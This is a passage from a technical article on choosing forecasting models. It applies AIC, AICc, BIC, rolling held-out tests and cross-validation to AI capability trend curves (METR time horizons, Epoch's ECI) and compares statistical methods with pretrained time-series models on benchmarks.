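A METR researcher replied that the curves should also be tested on data going back to 2019. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the longer record best. When the post's author added the earlier systems, the scores differed by only about 3 points. None of the smooth curves fit the visible bend in the trend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 very well.

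Averaging does not remove this disagreement. With equal weights on the straight line and the quadratic, the mean date is about March 2031, which is earlier than the straight line's whole 95% interval. Averaging the two probability distributions is more informative. It gives a 95% interval from roughly autumn 2028 to mid-2033, and most of that width comes from not knowing which curve is right.

### The argument for a hyperbolic trend

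A hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a finite date. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for systems released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

An argument for hyperbolic growth uses a different measure, the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR timed. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer. In METR's fits, the logarithm of the odds of success is

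a + b × log₂(minutes)

For people, a is 2.55 and b is −0.39. For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is −0.58, so it is more reliable on short tasks but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The two lines cross at about 4.5 hours. If an AI system's slope rises to match the human slope while its intercept stays higher, the lines never cross and the horizon becomes infinite. Steady improvement in the slope would therefore produce a hyperbolic trend.

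AICc favoured the hyperbolic curve for this measure but the exponential for METR's ordinary 50% horizon. With so few systems, the result was sensitive to which ones were included, and the comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. If there were 12 observations, the hyperbolic curve's extra parameter would add 4.7 to AICc's penalty, so it would need a residual variance about a third lower to match the exponential's score. One or two unusual systems could produce a difference of that size.

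A critic objected that the slopes of successive OpenAI models rise and fall without a consistent trend. The reply was that a regression across those models finds a noisy upward trend. The human comparison is even weaker, because METR has said that the people it timed may not have had strong enough incentives. The fitted curve gives them a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks, which puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 444 billion minutes. Raising that rate to 50% reduces the horizon to 36 minutes. AICc can compare two curves for this series, but it cannot show whether the series measures what the forecaster wants to predict.

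### One line or two?

Epoch AI used AIC and BIC to test whether AI progress had sped up. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch took the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and compared a straight line with two line segments that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

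| | One line | Two segments |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AICc, also counting the error variance | 52.6 | 51.1 |

Epoch AI reported the AIC and BIC figures, and the AICc figures can be calculated from them. AICc is more suitable than AIC for 17 observations, and it favours the break by about 1.5 points, which corresponds to weights of roughly 68% and 32%. The AIC gap is larger and gives weights of 93% and 7%, which looks like strong evidence for a break. BIC would favour the single line by about 2 points if the break date counted as three parameters, but that count was meant for breaks where the line jumps, and these segments meet.

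Epoch AI also drew 2,000 resampled datasets from the frontier models, and the two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages somewhat overstate the evidence, because resampling repeats some points and the criteria treat each repeat as new data, which favours the more complex model. The points are also not independent, because each record must be higher than the last.

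The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which might fit the same points without any break.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, relied less on information criteria. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks. To each it fitted eight curves:

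- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and for other models
- a line with at most one break, with BIC deciding whether to include it
- five curves that can bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

Epoch AI therefore used BIC only to choose the form of one candidate. To compare all eight, it fitted them to early data, measured their errors over the next six months, then added an observation and repeated the process.

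Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and other models did best across those three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

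The test is closer to real forecasting than AIC or BIC, but it still benefits from hindsight. The ECI tests begin in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. A forecaster at that time would have had no reason to include separate lines for reasoning models. The study was also published only about 22 months after the start of those tests, which leaves room for just three six-month periods without overlap. The many overlapping tests therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

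The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Which curves have forecast best since

The clearest failure is a curve that levels off early. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, because they fitted their curve to horizons in minutes and METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.

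The curve fitted by Ge and colleagues grew fastest in June 2025. An S-curve of this type grows fastest at half its ceiling, and the leading horizons were around 100 minutes at that point. This implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours early in 2026. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with separate S-curves for basic and reasoning abilities. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so these results do not count against it.

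The long-run exponential has been too slow. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours in January, and by March she considered that much too conservative. The single result for Opus 4.6 is not enough to tell which faster curve is right. Starting from Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time predicts 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and a 4.3-month doubling time predicts 7.2 hours. Both are inside METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

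The analysis adds further uncertainty, since METR found that reasonable ways of fitting the success curve change Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The fit that best predicted left-out tasks gave every AI system the same slope, which suggests that the separate slopes used in the hyperbolic argument are mostly noise.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The straight line and the quadratic diverge most at much longer horizons, so the least reliable data were those that would have best distinguished the two models. METR then added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR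 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A straight line fitted to that earlier period would have forecast too little progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the finding.

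dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits the data quite well. The two explanations imply different forecasts because a jump may not happen again.

Only some measures show a new break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend, while ECI and another capability index do not. METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

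Curves with a faster rate since 2024 have forecast better overall than the long-run exponential or an early plateau. The results do not yet distinguish a steady fast exponential from one that is still accelerating, so for a forecast several years ahead, averaging over both is safer than relying on the one with the slightly better score.

Even the curve that forecasts best applies only to the measure it was fitted to. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons estimated from ECI with data on AI's use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is less clearly specified than METR's tasks, so forecasting that work requires a series that measures it.

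## Testing the choice on held-out periods

A forecaster can check a model chosen with AICc or BIC by making forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and measuring the errors. This test does not require a likelihood or a parameter count, so it can compare an ARIMA model with exponential smoothing or a neural network.

### A rolling test step by step

Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of data and wants forecasts three months ahead.

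1. Set aside the last 24 months and use them for no decision at all.
2. Choose a first training window long enough to fit the largest candidate, such as the first 60 months.
3. Using only those 60 months, choose the differencing, drivers and lags, estimate the model and forecast month 63. For each driver, use only values or forecasts that were available at the time.
4. Add month 61 to the training window and repeat the whole of step 3, including the selection. Continue until the forecast for month 96, which makes 34 forecasts.
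5. Average the errors and compare them with those of rival methods over the same months, including a simple one such as repeating last year's value.
6. Run the winning method once on the 24 reserved months and report that error. Then refit the model to all 120 months.

Repeating the selection each month tests the selection method as well as the models, since the selected drivers can change from month to month. Only about 11 of the 34 forecasts cover periods that don't overlap, so the 34 provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

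The error measure should match the use of the forecast. Squared error favors forecasts of the mean, and absolute error favors forecasts of the median. For a forecast quantile, such as the level that demand should stay below 90% of the time, the usual measure is quantile loss. If demand is 10 units above that level, the loss is 18, and if it is 10 units below, the loss is 2.

Some error measures cannot separate the candidate models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, forecast daily rainfall at gauges where about 73% of days were dry. The median forecast was therefore nearly always zero, and models of very different sizes had identical absolute errors on at least 97% of the test periods.

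### Selecting on all the data first

A common mistake is to select the drivers once, using the whole series, and then run the rolling test with those drivers. By that point, the test periods have already influenced the selection.

In the earlier example of 50 useless, uncorrelated drivers and 100 observations, AIC selects about eight drivers, which makes forecasts of new data 29% worse. Suppose the forecaster selects the drivers from all 100 observations, estimates their coefficients from the first 80 and tests the model on the last 20. On average, the test error is about 11% lower than without any drivers, because AIC selected the drivers partly for their chance fit to those 20 observations. If the forecaster selects the drivers from only the first 80 observations, the test error is about 36% higher than without drivers, so the test correctly counts against the model.

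Comparing many methods on the same test periods causes a milder version of this problem. If 20 methods are equally good and their test errors vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 5%, the lowest error will be about 9% too low on average. The reserved months give an estimate without this bias. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* follows this approach by choosing each model's settings on a validation period and holding them fixed for a separate test period. The results were similar in both periods, which suggests that choosing the settings caused little overfitting in that study.

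### How held-out errors relate to AIC and BIC

For a least-squares regression, leave-one-out cross-validation requires only one fit, because the error for a left-out observation is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h. Here h is how much the fitted value moves with its own observation, the same quantity used earlier to count ridge regression's effective parameters. If all the values of h are equal, each is m/n for m coefficients, and the mean squared leave-one-out error is

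(SSE/n)/(1 − m/n)²

This is the GCV formula. Its logarithm, multiplied by n, is approximately n log(SSE/n) + 2m, which is AIC apart from a constant. Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation are equivalent in large samples if the model is correct. If the model is not correct, leave-one-out approximates TIC, because observations that strongly affect the estimates tend to have larger prediction errors when left out.

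In a small sample, leave-one-out error and AIC can select different models. In the 40-observation electricity example, the leave-one-out error with equal h is 1.306 for the model with only trend and season and 1.313 for the model with three drivers, so the smaller model wins very narrowly. It wins more clearly under AICc, but AIC selects the larger model.

Rolling one-step errors can behave like either AIC or BIC, depending on when the test begins. A forecast made after i observations has an estimation error of about k/i for k parameters. Early forecasts therefore penalise large models heavily, and a test that includes them favours small models. For long autoregressive series, Ing derives the equivalent penalty per parameter. If δ is the share of the data that comes before the first forecast, the penalty is approximately

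1 + log(1/δ)/(1 − δ)

| Share of data before the first forecast | Equivalent penalty per parameter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 5.7 |

A test that covers only the last part of the series is close to AIC, whose penalty is 2 per parameter. A test that starts as early as possible has a penalty of about 1 + log n per parameter, slightly more than BIC's log n.

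### Why a criterion can select better

Where held-out tests resemble information criteria, they differ mainly in how efficiently they use the data. Suppose a forecaster estimates the coefficient of one doubtful driver from the first half of a series, and keeps the driver if it reduces the squared error in the second half. However long the series is, a useless driver passes this test 35% of the time, compared with 16% under AIC. The test also misses more real drivers. With 100 observations and an expected t-statistic of 2.5, it misses about 25% of them, compared with 14% for AIC. Re-estimating the coefficient at every step makes the test more reliable, but it still uses the early observations only for fitting.

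*On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, by Inoue and Kilian, argues that when the process is stable, a suitable information criterion finds the best candidate with probability approaching 1, even if every candidate is misspecified. When models are chosen by simulated out-of-sample errors, the probability of selecting one with too many parameters stays above zero under standard assumptions, and the extra parameters make forecasts worse in finite samples. Inoue et al. (2013) report that Inoue and Kilian therefore recommend consistent criteria such as BIC. The argument is weaker for a forecaster who expects many small effects.

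Held-out tests have an advantage over information criteria when relationships change. In the earlier example of a driver whose effect ended after 60 of 100 observations, adding the driver improved AIC by 23 points but made forecasts worse. A rolling test over the last 20 observations gives a mean squared error of about 1.5 with the driver and 1.0 without it, so the forecaster would usually drop the driver.

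But this works only if the effect ends early enough. If it had ended after 95 observations, the same test would give about 1.25 with the driver and 1.75 without, and the forecaster would wrongly keep the driver. Inoue and Kilian conclude that when the forecaster has not modelled such a change, both methods can select a model that forecasts worse than the best candidate.

### Requiring a significant difference

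Some forecasters use the larger model only if its held-out errors are significantly smaller. The best-known test, by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, divides the average difference in loss between two forecasts by its standard error. Requiring significance at the 5% level favors the simpler model, much as a stricter penalty does.

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, examined whether selecting models with these tests improves forecasts. They simulated series of 50 to 200 observations, held out the second half of each for rolling one-step forecasts, and used the selected model to predict one more value.

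In the first experiment, the choice was between an autoregression with one lag and a model that also included one past error. With 50 observations, the significance test helped when the past error had little or no effect, but with 100 it mostly made forecasts worse. The usual critical values are wrong when one model contains the other, and using them made the choice far too conservative. Simulated critical values worked better, but AIC did about as well with much less computation.

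Two other experiments imitated economic data. One used a four-regime model of US output growth, and the other used UK inflation from a three-variable vector autoregression. The table shows the mean squared errors, with those for output growth multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Output growth, n = 100 | Output growth, n = 200 | Inflation, n = 100 | Inflation, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use past values only | 1.115 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 0.183 |
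| Always include past errors | 1.133 | 1.044 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| Lower held-out error | 1.113 | 1.041 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Lower held-out error, if significant | 1.112 | 1.038 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| AIC | 1.131 | 1.041 | 0.177 | 0.190 |

The significance test helped slightly in every column, but always using the simpler model was about as good or better. A method that leans towards the simpler model will look good whenever that model happens to forecast well. Costantini and Kunst conclude that the extra test does not systematically improve forecasts. (Their summary also says that it made the inflation forecasts worse, which their own figures contradict.)

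### Comparisons with many drivers

When many variables influence a series, the forecaster has more settings to choose, such as the number of factors and lags. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, compared four ways of choosing them. They forecast five US series, including inflation, unemployment and industrial production, for every month from 1980 to 2017 at horizons of 1 to 24 months. Some models used only a series' own past, while others added factors from 134 monthly series.

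Besides AIC and BIC, the study used a held-out test on the last quarter of the training data and five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each from the other four. It chose the settings again every two years. The table shows the percentage-point change, compared with choosing by BIC, in the share of variance that the forecasts explained.

| Method | Own past only | With factors |
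|---|---|---|
| AIC | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Held-out last quarter | −1.3 | −1.4 |

Only the held-out test was significantly worse than BIC. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trace most of its weakness to recessions. If the last 25% of the training data covers only growth, the test favours settings that suit growth, whereas cross-validation averages over the whole history. For models that use only the series' own past values, AIC and cross-validation both did about 3 points better than BIC during recessions.

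These results support using a criterion or cross-validation to choose the settings within each training window, and saving the rolling test for comparing a few complete methods. However, five-fold cross-validation is valid for a time series only if the model leaves no autocorrelation in the residuals, and direct forecasts several months ahead usually leave some.

Cross-validation had a clearer advantage over BIC in Uniejewski's electricity price models. Those models were built by selecting from separate terms, whereas factor models condense the drivers first, which leaves less to select.

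Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the type of model mattered more than how they tuned it. Nonlinear methods raised the share of variance explained by up to 23 percentage points, with the largest gains generally at long horizons. On average, the lasso and ridge regression did not improve on factors.

### Methods without a comparable likelihood

One of those nonlinear methods was the random forest, which averages the forecasts of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree groups past observations by the values of their drivers, then predicts the average of the group the new observation falls into. A random forest has no standard likelihood and no obvious number of parameters, so a forecaster cannot calculate an AIC for it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that cross-validation works for any model, including those for which nobody can derive a criterion.

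Information criteria cannot always be used to compare pre-trained forecasting models with other models. Developers train these large neural networks once, on a huge collection of series, and forecasters apply them to new series without refitting them. Google's TimesFM has no likelihood, because its developers trained it to minimise squared error and quantile loss. Amazon's original Chronos has one, but it assigns probabilities to rounded values rather than a density to the series, so its score would not be comparable with an ARIMA model's.

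AIC's parameter penalty makes no sense for a pretrained model like Chronos-2 either. The model has 119 million parameters, which would add 238 million to AIC, yet the forecaster estimates none of them from the series being forecast. A penalty of zero would be more appropriate, provided the developers did not train the model on that series. Held-out forecasts are the only practical way to compare such a model with others.

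### ARIMA and exponential smoothing against pre-trained models

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison on 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and economics, 46 of which include outside drivers. Each task has up to 20 forecast dates. A model's skill is the percentage by which its error, on a geometric average over the tasks, is lower than that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

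The statistical methods include AutoARIMA and AutoETS, which by default select the ARIMA or exponential smoothing model with the lowest AICc. The table adds newer results from *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, September 2026), a report by the developers of t0-beta.

| Model | Accepts drivers | Skill on quantile loss | Skill on absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | Yes | 48.7 | – |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 47.3 | 35.5 |
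| t0-beta | Yes | 46.7 | – |
| TiRex | No | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| AutoARIMA | Yes | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| AutoETS | No | −26.8 | 2.3 |

TimesFM-3.0's quantile loss is about 35% lower than AutoARIMA's, and Chronos-2's absolute error is about 27% lower. AutoETS has a negative skill score on quantile loss, yet it beats other models more often than the seasonal naive forecast does. A few extremely poor forecast distributions probably explain the negative score.

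The comparison puts the statistical methods at some disadvantage. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them only the latest 1,000 values of each series, and AutoARIMA exceeded the time limit on four tasks, which counted as seasonal naive forecasts. They do not say whether AutoARIMA received the drivers. Many tasks also use hourly or finer data, unlike the short monthly and quarterly series for which forecasters most need information criteria. Weighting each frequency equally lowers Chronos-2's skill on quantile loss to 44.1 and raises that of a combination of statistical models from 20.7 to 23.2, but the gap is still wide.

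TiRex ignores drivers and still has a quantile loss 27% below AutoARIMA's, so most of the lead does not come from using them. But drivers do raise Chronos-2's skill from 40.9 to 47.0 on the 42 tasks with drivers that vary over time.

The effect of adding drivers varies widely between tasks. Meyer and colleagues ran the smaller t0-alpha with and without drivers on 30 tasks in which some drivers' future values were known. Adding drivers raised its overall skill from 36.7 to 43.0 but made 11 of the 30 tasks worse. For German electricity prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut the quantile loss by 51%. On a 15-minute electricity series, weather data raised the loss by up to 15%. A forecaster who uses a pre-trained model therefore still has to select drivers, using a rolling test instead of AICc.

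### Test series in the training data

Developers of pre-trained models collect training data from many of the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. If a model's training data include the test period, that period is not held out. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites documented cases in which such leaks improved test scores by more than 50%, enough to account for the whole gap between Chronos-2 and AutoARIMA. It also finds that an hourly traffic dataset appears to have been in both the training data and a reported test of the first TimesFM.

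In fev-bench, developers must report any overlap between their model's training data and the benchmark, and Shchur and colleagues replace the affected results with those of an older model that had no overlap. The ranking of the other models did not change when they instead dropped the ten affected tasks and left out one model with too much overlap. Both approaches rely on developers reporting accurately, and neither removes indirect leaks, where the training data include series closely related to those in the benchmark.

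Yang and colleagues measured the effect of direct leaks by comparing rain gauges in the original Chronos training data with nearby gauges outside it. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge's record was below about 5% of the model's loss, or 6% when allowing for storms that affect neighbouring gauges together. In a separate experiment, they added copies of series to the training data of several models. Most models had to train on a copy between 8 and 80 times before they forecast it noticeably better, whereas Chronos probably trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once.

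A 5% advantage would explain little of the gap between Chronos-2 and AutoARIMA, but Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from one family of models and one kind of data. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on related series from the same period changed a small model's error by about 12% on average.

The safest test uses only periods after the pre-trained model's training data end. A forecaster should compare all the methods over those periods, rather than comparing one model's recent errors with its older ones, because some periods are easier to forecast than others. In the rainfall data, the difference between decades was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data.
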